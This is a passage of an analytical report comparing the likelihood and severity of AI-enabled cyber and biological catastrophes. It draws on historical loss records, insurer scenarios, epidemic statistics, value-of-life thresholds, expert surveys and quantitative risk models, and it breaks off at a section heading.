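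No row is direct evidence of when the first catastrophe would happen. More frequent cyberattacks create more chances for an extreme attack, so it is reasonable to suspect that a cyber catastrophe would come first. An estimate would require knowing how often an attack becomes a catastrophe, which neither test scores nor counts of exploited flaws measure.

The same evidence can't show whether cyber or biological misuse would be worse, because the results don't depend on how much harm would follow. AISI's network takes 32 steps to capture whether it represents a bakery chain or a bank. In Hong and colleagues' trial, success meant producing a working sample, and the result would have been the same whether a real virus made with those skills could infect ten people or ten million.

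## What loss records show about severity

Analysts judge how bad an attack could be by starting from the losses in earlier disasters. They usually measure cyberattacks in dollars and epidemics in deaths, so comparing the two also requires deciding how many dollars of damage to treat as equivalent to one death.

### Twenty-four cyber catastrophes

In 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but wiped its victims' data. It spread to at least 65 countries. The White House put the damage at $10 billion, or about $13 billion in 2025 prices. Little of that seems to have fallen on Ukraine, the country under attack. Tom Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the damage there at $560 million.

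In 2024, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world. One analytics firm, Parametrix, estimated the loss at $5.4 billion, while another, Cyence, put it at $1 billion to $3 billion, with a best estimate of $1.7 billion. Johansmeyer, in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, prefers the lower figure, partly for the good reason that insurers had told him the total loss was not far above the insured part. He also objects that the higher figure would make the outage costlier than the WannaCry attack of 2017, but this is a weak reason because the outage may have been costlier. The outage shows how many organisations one supplier's mistake can stop at once, but not what the same failure would cost if someone were trying to prevent recovery.

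Both events are in the catalogue that Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, compiled from public estimates. It covers 24 events between 1998 and 2024 that hit many victims and cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. Together they cost about $356 billion, with a median loss of about $5 billion and a mean of $14.8 billion. The most expensive are two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, at about $73 billion each. NotPetya ranks tenth. Because the catalogue leaves out smaller attacks and any attack on a single victim, it does not represent typical cyberattacks.

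About 82% of the total dates from 1998 to 2004, and no event since 2009 has reached the average. Johansmeyer thinks that defences have matured and that economies can absorb such losses. Cyber losses over the 27 years were only slightly more than the $320 billion he gives for natural disasters in 2024 alone. The slides *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) put that year's natural disaster losses at $635.8 billion, nearly double the cyber total.

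The estimates are poor, as he admits. Many come from popular lists of "worst viruses", which may all have copied one original figure. Published estimates for NotPetya range from $3 billion to $57 billion. Three worms, SoBig, MyDoom and Klez, make up more than half of the total. For all three, he chose figures close to those of a single firm, mi2g, which critics accused of spreading fear about cyberterrorism. If mi2g's figures were too high, the decline since 2004 was smaller than it appears. Some recent entries may be too low. The $1.6 billion listed for the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, a US medical payments company, is the upper end of what its owner expected to lose, so it seems to omit the cost to hospitals and pharmacies.

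None of the 24 events reached $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophic loss in the survey that MIT summarised. This is only limited reassurance, because even if such an event had a 5% chance of happening each year, there would be a one-in-four chance of seeing none in 27 years. A power law fitted to the 24 losses has an exponent of about 0.5 and predicts two events above $100 billion. If that power law were correct, there would be a one-in-ten chance of seeing none. Their absence is therefore too weak as evidence to reject the power law, but it also gives little reason to rely on it.

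### The $3.5 trillion scenario

When loss records contain no examples of an event, insurers turn to scenarios. In *Counting the economic cost*, the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies imagine a cyberattack on a major payments system. Businesses can't take payments, supply chains stall and consumers lose confidence. Over five years, world output is on average $3.5 trillion lower than it would have been without the attack, and $1.1 trillion of that loss falls on the United States. The mildest version of the scenario costs $2.3 trillion and the most severe costs $16 trillion.

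Lloyd's average estimate is nearly 50 times the largest loss in Johansmeyer's catalogue, so almost all of it depends on assumptions about how disruption would spread. Lloyd's expects a full recovery by the third year. It notes that most payment companies run their own software and share few weaknesses, so an attack would have to be extremely sophisticated to bring down the system. The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion* quotes Lloyd's acknowledging that attacks of this kind "have never been seen". Johansmeyer finds it hard to give such extrapolations much credence.

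Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $140 billion, which implies a 4% chance of the attack. The period that the 4% covers is less clear. Lloyd's says it estimates likelihoods within a five-year outlook, but it calls the mildest version a 1-in-30-year event, which would normally mean a chance of about 3.3% every year. If the 4% were annual, the expected loss over five years would be about $700 billion instead of $140 billion.

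The same modellers also estimated the losses from a natural pandemic. Lloyd's (2024) put the average loss at $13.6 trillion over five years, with a range of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, and the expected loss at $396 billion, which implies a 2.9% chance of such a pandemic. If both sets of figures are for five years, the pandemic is less likely than the cyberattack but has nearly three times the expected loss. A loss of at least $2.3 trillion is more likely to come from the cyberattack (4% against 2.9%), but a loss of at least $7.3 trillion is more likely to come from the pandemic (2.9% against 0.7% at most). Lloyd's didn't model pandemics that cost less than $7.3 trillion, and including them might eliminate the cyberattack's lead at the lower level. Both models measure lost output, so deaths from the pandemic count only to the extent that they reduce GDP.

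The cyber scenario is set in 2023, three years before Anthropic announced Mythos, and the evidence from insurers since then is mixed. According to Hinton (2026), in *Swiss Re*, a September 2026 study of systemic risks by the reinsurer Swiss Re and the London School of Economics concluded that "extreme cyber accumulation", in which one event hits many insured companies at once, is more than private insurers can carry. Yet Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* (2026) reports that cyber insurance prices fell for a fourth consecutive year. Sellers (2026), in *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold*, points out that prices were still falling in October, when Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, was warning of a tenfold rise in cyber risk from AI.

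Falling insurance prices are some evidence against a tenfold rise in ordinary claims, but much weaker evidence about the most extreme losses. Competition among insurers pushes prices down regardless of the risk, and insurers have no reason to charge for extreme losses they have capped or excluded.

### Why AI could make past cyber losses a poor guide

Johansmeyer's catalogue ends in 2024, when AI still did little for attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) reports that about fifty experts who met in July 2025 broadly agreed that attackers had adopted AI gradually, because their old methods still worked and made money. The loss record therefore can't show what happens once attackers rely on AI for more than improving their existing methods.

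The experts expected AI agents that plan and carry out many steps by themselves to lower the cost of sophisticated attacks. If the ability to mount an attack like NotPetya spreads from a few states to many groups, the most damaging kinds of attack may become more common. Past losses also reflect attackers' restraint as well as technical limits. A ransomware gang wants its victims to stay in business long enough to pay, and a government may hold back for fear of retaliation. New attackers may have different aims and may not show the same restraint.

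There are also reasons to expect smaller losses. Some of the experts thought AI would let defenders close software flaws faster than attackers could exploit them, though people would remain easy to deceive. In an article for War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer argues that cyber damage is limited because it is reversible. Hurricane Ida left tens of thousands of separate places to repair, many of them hard to reach, while a company can often restore its systems from a backup. This argument is persuasive for attacks on data and ordinary office systems, but much less so for attacks that ruin physical equipment or also destroy the backups.

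Loss records are therefore probably a better guide to the size of a common cyberattack than to the size of the largest one AI could make possible. Any estimate of how much larger that attack would be depends on judgement.

### Small attacks, enormous epidemics

Outside war, deliberate biological attacks have killed very few people. A religious group in Oregon contaminated restaurant food in 1984 and made 751 people ill, but nobody died. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 and killed nobody. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people. Japan's army killed far more people with disease in China during the Second World War, but it had a state programme and operated in occupied territory.

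Natural diseases have done far more harm. Countries reported about 7 million deaths from COVID-19. The World Health Organization, which tried to include unreported deaths, estimated about 15 million for 2020 and 2021 alone. The 1918 influenza killed more than 30 million people, according to Medical Xpress' *Statistics say large pandemics are more likely than we thought* (2021).

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average 4.9 million. If the true mean is finite, the largest toll's share of the total should shrink towards zero as more epidemics are counted, but it did not.

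Since an epidemic can't kill more people than there are, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the tolls so that the world's population, 7.7 billion, corresponded to infinity. They fitted a power-law tail to the epidemics above about 200,000 deaths, then converted the result back to the original scale. This gave a mean of 7 million deaths per epidemic, over 40% more than the simple average. To allow for unreliable records, they repeated the analysis 10,000 times with each toll altered at random by up to 20%, and the tail stayed just as heavy. But errors in ancient death tolls may be much larger than 20%, and chroniclers may have tended to err in the same direction.

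The tail estimate is uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb put one divided by the exponent at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. A value below 1 is well within the margin of error and would make the mean finite even without a cap.

Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution, which has a finite mean, fit them equally well. Data simulated from that distribution looked just like the real data, even on the tests Cirillo and Taleb had used. A power law adequately described only the 21 largest epidemics, and its exponent kept rising as Corral raised the cut-off, so the data don't determine a single value for the exponent.

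Corral's criticism undermines the claim that the mean is infinite, but the values Corral fitted still give a mean of about 25 million deaths per epidemic. More than half of that comes from epidemics with more deaths than there are people alive. Excluding these impossible cases lowers the mean to about 11 million, which is higher than Cirillo and Taleb's 7 million. The two analyses use different mathematical forms for the tail, but both imply a mean of many millions of deaths per epidemic and a median well under a million.

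Neither of them estimates how often such epidemics occur. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, estimated this from a dataset that begins in 1600. They measured an epidemic's intensity by its deaths per year as a share of the world's population, so that population growth alone would not make epidemics look worse. The tail again followed a power law, with an exponent of 0.71, so the probability falls slowly as intensity rises. In the tail, epidemics of at least twice a given intensity are about 61% as likely as epidemics of at least that intensity.

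The yearly number of epidemics varied ninefold over the four centuries, so the annual probability of an extreme one varied too. Copies of the paper in circulation give two different ranges for the annual probability of an event like the 1918 pandemic, 0.27% to 1.9% and 0.11% to 0.89%. If such an event kills 30 million people, expected deaths range from 33,000 to 570,000 a year across these estimates. Some of the variation in the number of epidemics may come from poor records, since a small outbreak was less likely to be recorded in 1650 than in 1950. Most of the period also came before antibiotics and modern vaccines, while air travel now spreads disease faster.

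### From natural pandemics to attacks

Natural pandemics show that a disease can kill tens of millions of people, but they are not evidence of how likely an attacker is to cause that many deaths.

Animals infect people with new viruses all the time, but nearly all of these infections die out, and historians write about the few that spread. Cirillo and Taleb's list includes only epidemics that killed at least 1,000 people, so their average toll of 7 million applies to epidemics that had already taken hold. Most would-be attackers might fail long before that point.

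If one attempt in 100 led to an epidemic of average size, the expected toll would be 70,000 deaths per attempt. At one in 10,000, it would be 700. We can't tell from past attacks which rate is closer to the truth. If there have been 20 attempts outside war and none has started an epidemic, that result would occur 82% of the time at a rate of one in 100, and almost always at one in 10,000. Few of those attackers used a contagious disease, so the record is even less informative about the attacks people fear most.

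Death tolls from natural epidemics aren't a firm upper limit either. If biological design tools have the effect Sandbrink feared, the 1918 toll would be too low as a worst case, though nobody can estimate how much too low from natural epidemics alone.

### What thresholds imply about the value of a life

A catastrophe threshold set as either a number of deaths or a dollar loss implies an exchange rate between the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the full report of the survey that MIT summarised, sets the threshold at 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death.

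The survey's lower levels equate casualties with dollars at different rates. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 casualties or $1 million to $100 million, which is about $1 million per casualty. "Severe" harm went up to 1 million deaths or $10 billion, so the implied value of a life at the top of that level was $10,000, about a hundredth of the value at the top of the level below. As the paper describes these levels, a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, such as NotPetya's $13 billion in 2025 prices, belongs to none of them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the different kinds of harm at each level might not be equivalent, but say they needed a common scale and used the best they could find.

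Economists use the *value of a statistical life* as a standard way to compare money with risks to life. It is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying that together prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $132 to lower their risk by 1 in 100,000, the value is $13.2 million, which is the figure the US Department of Transportation has set for analyses in 2023 dollars. The figure applies to small changes in risk, so it isn't the price of a particular person's life or what someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

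At that value, 1 million deaths are equivalent to $13.2 trillion, which is 132 times the other half of the survey's threshold. The thresholds in California's law and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* imply quite different rates:

| Threshold | People | Dollars | Dollars per person | Deaths equivalent to the dollar half, at $13.2 million each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues' survey | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 | 7,600 |
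| California's SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million | 76 |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | "Thousands" killed or gravely injured, read as 2,000 | "Hundreds of billions", read as $200 billion | $100 million | 15,000 |

California's rate is close to the official one, although the law counts serious injuries along with deaths. OpenAI's wording is too loose to give an exact rate, but if "thousands" means 5,000, the rate is $40 million. On either reading, OpenAI's threshold requires a larger financial loss than the official value would, so the framework sets a relatively high bar for costly cyberattacks that kill nobody.

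The survey's definition of "catastrophe" is lenient towards cyberattacks. An attack that costs $100 billion and kills no one counts as a catastrophe, as does an epidemic that kills a million people, although at the official value of a statistical life the attack is equivalent to about 7,600 deaths. Two experts could therefore report the same chance of catastrophe, one from cyberattacks and the other from biology, while thinking of harms that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

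The low dollar threshold also makes it easier for a biological event to count. An epidemic would probably cost $100 billion long before it killed a million people, given that even the mildest pandemic modelled by Lloyd's costs $7.3 trillion. The definition would therefore cover most serious epidemics, but its weakness is that it gives the same label to every event above the threshold, from a $100 billion network failure to a repeat of the 1918 influenza pandemic.

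The choice of threshold also changes how severe past cyberattacks appear. Of Johansmeyer's 24 cyber catastrophes, 22 reached $1 billion and none reached $100 billion. Some of those 22 might not have met California's definition even if AI had carried them out, because the law counts property damage and much of the cost of a cyberattack is lost business.

### Deaths and dollars together

The next table converts cyber losses into deaths at $13.2 million per death. It leaves out any deaths the cyberattacks caused and all the economic costs of the diseases, so it understates the biological harm.

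| Event or estimate | Original measure | Deaths or equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | 5 deaths | 5 |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $1.7 billion | 130 |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $13 billion | 980 |
| SoBig, 2003 | $73 billion | 5,500 |
| All 24 cyber catastrophes | $356 billion | 27,000 |
| Median epidemic in Cirillo and Taleb's list | 76,000 deaths | 76,000 |
| Lloyd's cyber scenario, average | $3.5 trillion | 265,000 |
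| Lloyd's cyber scenario, most severe | $16 trillion | 1.2 million |
| COVID-19, reported deaths | 7 million deaths | 7 million |
| Influenza of 1918 | Over 30 million deaths | Over 30 million |

Outside war, the costliest cyberattacks have done more damage than any deliberate biological attack, even counting the clean-up after the anthrax letters, which cost hundreds of millions of dollars. But the median natural epidemic on Cirillo and Taleb's list did nearly three times as much harm as all 24 cyber catastrophes combined, and COVID-19 did more than the most severe attack that Lloyd's imagined. The case for biology as the worse threat therefore depends on an attacker being able to cause something like a natural pandemic, which none has yet done.

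Using the official value per death for disasters this large is questionable, because it is based on what people pay to avoid small risks. Multiplying it by 30 million deaths gives $396 trillion, several times what the whole world produces in a year, and people can't pay more than they have. Some might also argue that a death should count for more when it is one of millions, because whole communities may not recover.

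The most severe Lloyd's scenario, a $16 trillion loss, would match the reported deaths from COVID-19 only if each death were valued at $2.3 million, about a sixth of the official value. At the $100,000 per death implied by the survey, the same loss would equal 160 million deaths, more than five times the toll given here for the 1918 pandemic.

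## What expert surveys measure

Neither test results nor loss records give the probability of a catastrophic attack in the next few years, so researchers ask experts to estimate it. The main estimates from two recent surveys were 21% and 0.3%, but they conflict much less than they seem to because the experts answered different questions.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

The survey that MIT summarised used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round.

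The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the five years to September 2030. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 60 points on "substantial", 25 on "severe" and 15 on "catastrophic" was giving a 15% chance of catastrophe. They did this once for "business as usual", with no further measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", with cost-effective measures. The researchers deliberately kept the second scenario vague, so the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

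Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" (95% interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and 21.0% for "weapons and cyberattacks" (15.1% to 27.5%). Both averages fell to 12% with pragmatic mitigations. The intervals show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and the true probability could lie well outside them.

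The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, so the 21.0% comes from at most 84 people. Saeri and colleagues warn that such specialists may be unusually worried about their own subject, and that they have no track record as forecasters.

The study also gives each risk an average severity score. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and competition between AI developers all scored 3.49 out of 5. But ranking risks by this score is not the same as ranking them by expected harm, because the average treats the steps between levels as equal, while the dollar losses at each level are roughly a hundred times those at the level below. A risk that is certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, and so does one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. The first costs at most $100 million,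 while the second has an expected cost of at least $50 billion.

### Why the study can't rank cyber against biology

The category "weapons and cyberattacks" includes malicious software, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each expert gave one set of probabilities for the whole category. If we ignore the other weapons and assume that cyber and biological catastrophes are independent, the 21% is consistent with 20% for cyber and about 1% for biology, with the reverse, or with about 11% for each. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are coarse and say that finer ones would have made the survey too long.

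Cyber may account for much of the figure. Burnham reports in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, attributed the category's high rank mainly to AI's skill at coding and the amount of infrastructure that runs on software. But that is one researcher's interpretation, and nobody asked the experts to divide up their answers.

The other obstacle is the definition of "catastrophic". An event can qualify through deaths or through financial losses, and dividing the dollar threshold by the death threshold gives an amount per death far below the official value of a life. The full scale covers ten kinds of harm, and power cuts across several countries also qualify, so a cyberattack could count as catastrophic without reaching either threshold.

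The experts also didn't all apply the dollar figure in the same way. Saeri and colleagues had raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. One expert still wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already exceed a catastrophic level of "$20b per year". That level isn't on the scale, but $20 billion a year for five years makes $100 billion, so this expert was probably adding up losses over the whole period. Others may have pictured a single disastrous attack.

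That expert also counted all the harm from any attack that involved AI, including attacks that might have happened without it. Another expert, commenting on a different risk, asked whether the researchers wanted "absolute harm" or "a causal contrast with some non-AI status quo", which is the only one of the two that would show how much harm AI adds.

The study therefore gives a combined chance of catastrophe from cyber, biological and other weapons. It doesn't show which threat would come first, because the experts didn't say when in the five years they expected the harm. It also gives little information about the worst outcomes, because the top level of harm has no upper limit.

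### How 12% became a figure about pathogens

In July 2026, Axios reported that the AI risk most industry leaders fear in private is a killer pathogen. It supported this with the study's figures of 12% for dangerous capabilities and "another 12%" for "AI-enabled weapons and mass-harm capabilities".

Neither figure is an estimate for pathogens specifically. The first also covers deception, political manipulation and hacking, and it includes harm from accidents as well as misuse. The second covers cyberattacks, which Burnham's article for MIT's business school includes in the category's name but Axios leaves out.

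The two categories also overlap, so adding their figures to get 24%, as the phrase "another 12%" suggests, could count the same attack twice. Saeri and colleagues note that AI help with making a biological weapon could belong in both categories.

Axios correctly stated the threshold as deaths or dollars, and it said that the pathogen scenario wasn't likely. It was also right that the study's categories include biological weapons. An expert who gives the whole weapons category 12% can't consistently give a biological attack more than that, so 12% could serve as a ceiling, but the expert's estimate for biology alone might be 10% or 0.1%.

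Axios made a different slip in another article on the study. The article opened with a one-in-five chance of weapons capabilities or mass harm "that could kill millions", but didn't mention the financial part of the threshold until a few paragraphs later.

### One channel, one death toll, one year

A narrower question is easier to interpret. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study from the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

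If that annual probability stayed the same, the chance over five years would be about 1.5%, still far below the Delphi study's 21%. Part of the gap exists because the Delphi category includes cyberattacks and counts financial losses as well as deaths. Another part may exist because Saeri and colleagues report means, while the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians. If five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 20%, the median is 0.3% but the mean is 4.3%. The difference in death thresholds narrows the gap, because the Institute's threshold is 100,000 deaths and the Delphi study's is a million.

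The researchers also asked how the forecast would change if AI gained certain abilities by early 2026. The median rose to 1.5% if a model matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if companies then protected their models against misuse and the law required DNA sellers to screen orders.

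These conditional questions come closer to isolating AI's contribution, but the 0.3% forecast already includes whatever help the experts expected AI to give attackers by 2028. The rise to 1.5% is their estimate of how much the risk in 2028 would increase if one particular ability arrived early.

Most participants expected AI to reach that ability after 2030, but the researchers found that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025. The current estimate isn't necessarily 1.5%, because experts who see a test beaten five years early may decide that it matters less than they had thought.

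A later survey with a different panel suggests that some forecasters did see it that way. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues again found a median of 0.3% for 2028. They had broadened the question to also count outbreaks that cost $1 trillion and to include laboratory accidents as "human-caused". The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

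Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters to predict what share of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, before its results were known. The median prediction was 27%, and the result was 5.2%. Virologists were furthest off, at 40%, while people with strong forecasting records predicted 16%. The groups were small and this was only one trial, so it can't establish who forecasts best, but it is a reason not to rely on specialists alone. After learning the result, the panel lowered its median forecast for a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

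A question like this can help compare how likely the two kinds of attack are if someone also asks it about cyberattacks. It doesn't measure how bad the worst attack would be, because an epidemic that killed 150,000 people and one that killed 150 million would both count as a "yes".

### Severity at two years and at ten

For the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026*, respondents scored 33 global risks from 1 to 7 for "likely impact (severity)" over two years and over ten. "Likely impact" could mean how much harm an event would cause if it happened, or that harm weighted by the event's probability. A respondent who considers a deadly pandemic very improbable might give it a 7 on the first reading and a 2 on the second.

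The World Economic Forum ranked "cyber insecurity" sixth among risks over the next two years and eighth over the next ten, based on its survey, and no biological risk made either top ten. The lower ten-year rank doesn't show that respondents expect the cyber danger to shrink, because its score may have risen while other scores rose more. A higher score at ten years would be hard to interpret, because respondents may expect the harm to come later or to be larger when it comes. The category also includes attacks made without AI.

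The Forum asks about likelihood separately, which is a strength. Respondents choose the one risk they think is most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026, and the Forum counts the votes. But if every respondent thought a cyber crisis was the second most likely, it would get no votes.

### Asking what comes first

Some surveys ask experts when they expect AI to cause serious harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cost $100 billion. The experts gave even odds that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or an AI error in critical infrastructure, and less often the deliberate use of AI as a weapon.

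This somewhat supports the view that cyber threats come first. But errors don't count as misuse, and the first event to kill 50 people may have a different source from the first to kill a million.

The same survey estimates AI's effect by asking for forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress. For 2031, the median expert predicted $46 billion in cybercrime losses reported to the FBI with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The catastrophe question used the same two scenarios but counted deaths, with a threshold of a tenth of the world's population, so its answers can't be compared with the cybercrime forecasts.

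Separate questions about cyber and biology can also differ in deadline and scope. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) had a deadline of July 2026 and covered only attacks by states on critical infrastructure in G20 countries. The Initiative's question about bioengineering had a deadline of 2030 and did not restrict who could be responsible.

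### Questions that would separate the claims

The questions below would distinguish between the claims. An "attack" means a deliberate act, or a linked series of such acts by the same people, with or without AI. Deaths and losses count if they occur within two years of the attack's start.

| Wording | What the answers would show |
|---|---|
| 1. "What is the probability that at least one cyberattack starting in 2027–2031 kills more than 1,000 people? More than 100,000? More than 10 million?" Then the same for a biological attack. | Which is likelier, at each size |
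| 2. "What is the probability that at least one such attack costs more than $10 billion? More than $100 billion? More than $1 trillion?" For each channel. | The same in money, without mixing it with deaths |
| 3. "Which will start first: a cyberattack that kills more than 1,000 people, or a biological attack that does? Or will neither start by the end of 2031?" | Which comes first |
| 4. "Suppose an attack kills more than 1,000 people. What death toll would it have a 1-in-100 chance of exceeding?" For each channel. | Which has the worse extremes |
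| 5. "Answer question 1 again, supposing that attackers can't use any AI model released after 2022, while defenders keep all their tools." | How much AI misuse adds |

Surveys need to ask about several severity thresholds because one of the two risks may be more likely to exceed a low threshold and the other more likely to exceed a high one. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports a similar pattern in an earlier forecasting tournament, where biorisk experts expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths than skilled generalists did, but fewer with at least 100,000. Asking about only one of those thresholds would have given a misleading picture of which group was more worried.

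In question 5, defenders keep their AI because taking it away from everyone would measure AI's overall effect, including the attacks it prevents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an expert puts the probability of a cyberattack above some threshold at 4% with AI and 3% without it, and the probability of a biological attack at 1.5% with AI and 0.5% without it. The cyberattack is more likely. AI adds one percentage point to each risk, but it triples the biological risk and raises the cyber risk by only a third. Both "AI makes biology more dangerous" and "AI makes cyber more dangerous" would be fair summaries of these answers, so researchers should publish all four numbers.

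The same people should answer for both channels. If cyber specialists rate only cyber and biologists rate only biology, a difference in the ratings may just reflect how pessimistic each group is. The whole set takes 21 answers, a manageable number. Modellers could then use the results as inputs, as *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* does with other expert estimates.

Question 5 is the hardest to answer well, and nobody can ever check the answers, because attackers will have the newer models. Researchers can at least test the respondents' judgement by asking them to predict the results of trials that will finish soon, as Parry and colleagues did.

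## What a coherent ranking of cyber and biological misuse requires

Expert forecasts can supply some of the numbers for a ranking, but estimating harm requires combining them with other evidence. Luca Righetti, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, has done this for one kind of biological attack, and Murray and colleagues have done it for nine kinds of cyberattack. Neither project compares biological harm with cyber harm.

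### From test results to expected harm

Righetti's report, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, covers "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who act without direction from a state or a terrorist organisation. It counts an outbreak as an epidemic if more than 10,000 people die. Righetti multiplies six estimates:

- how many people have a relevant education and enough money
- what share of them could make a virus in a laboratory
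- what share of those would get past practical obstacles and the police
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely a released virus is to start an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

The first three inputs imply that about 89,000 people worldwide could do it without further help from AI, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000. Righetti estimates that 0.3 per million biologists with a laboratory doctorate would try each year, and a much lower share of everyone else. He gives a released virus a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, and estimates that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average. A computer simulation that repeatedly draws each input from its range produces an annual probability of 0.15% and 2,000 expected deaths a year.

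Righetti then supposes that in one test AI enables an extra 10 in every 100 science graduates to complete the laboratory work, and that in another security experts rate attack plans made with AI as satisfactory. The number of capable people rises to 981,000, the annual probability to 1.05% (range 0.15% to 12.75%) and expected deaths to 14,000 a year (1,200 to 305,000). Some of this increase comes from a further assumption that people without a biology doctorate would be twice as likely to try once they knew that AI had improved their chances. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no such gain in laboratory success with the models of mid-2025.

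Murray and colleagues begin with a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. For ransomware attacks on small firms, the calculation is:

10 gangs × 200 attempts a year × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success = $102 million a year

The success rate is low because a gang has to get through every step of the attack. If an attack has ten steps and each works 76% of the time, all ten will work in about 6.4% of attempts. If AI raised each step to 80%, the whole attack would succeed 10.7% of the time, so modest help at many steps can have a large combined effect.

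To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts how each number would change if a model could solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates for a single scenario, so they used a language model playing five different experts to produce the figures for the other eight scenarios. In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' estimate of the most likely number of gangs rose from 10 to 12 with the best AI of late 2025, and to 18 with AI that could solve every task.

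With the AI of late 2025, expected losses rose in seven of the nine scenarios but fell for espionage by the most capable states and for ransomware attacks on large firms. The simulated experts argued that AI would hinder such skilled attackers. Part of the fall comes from the method, though, because the experts gave narrower and less skewed ranges than the estimates without AI, which lowered the average.

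### How far to trust the results

Both projects checked their work. Murray and colleagues scaled up the ransom income of their ten gangs to all criminals in that business and got about $600 million a year, close to an outside estimate of $813 million for 2024. This supports the starting figures but not the estimated effect of AI. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times as large.

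Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed Righetti's model and gave their own estimates. At the median, they estimated that annual probability rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and yearly deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. They had read Righetti's draft first, so their estimates support the model less than independent ones would. The Forecasting Research Institute's 0.3% forecast for 2028 is not a separate check either, because Righetti co-wrote that survey and used its answers in the model.

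Intent is the weakest input in the biological model. Righetti compared several ways of estimating how many science graduates would try to start an epidemic. Past attempts to use unconventional weapons suggest about 0.01 per million a year, while known plots against US presidents suggest about 0.1. Survey answers ranged from 0.01 to 100. He settled on 0.03, with a range from 0.003 to 0.3. The surveyed experts also split into two camps on whether a virus already known to science would spread if released.

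The weakest assumption in the cyber models is that defenders don't respond. Murray and colleagues left the response out because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, but over several years the omission could matter a good deal. They also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards, and don't model extreme losses separately.

A ranking by expected harm needs average deaths, but Righetti's biological estimates of 2,000 and 14,000 deaths are medians from a simulation. If the results follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for lopsided data, his ranges imply averages of about 8,000 and 58,000. These averages depend heavily on the least certain part of each range.

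Righetti values the extra 12,000 deaths a year at about $100 billion and concludes that this would meet OpenAI's definition of "severe harm". But that definition refers to damage that actually occurs, and the $100 billion is an average over years, nearly all of which have no epidemic. In this scenario, AI changes only the probability of an epidemic. Any epidemic in the model kills over 10,000 people, so it would pass OpenAI's threshold with or without AI.

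### What officials and developers do instead

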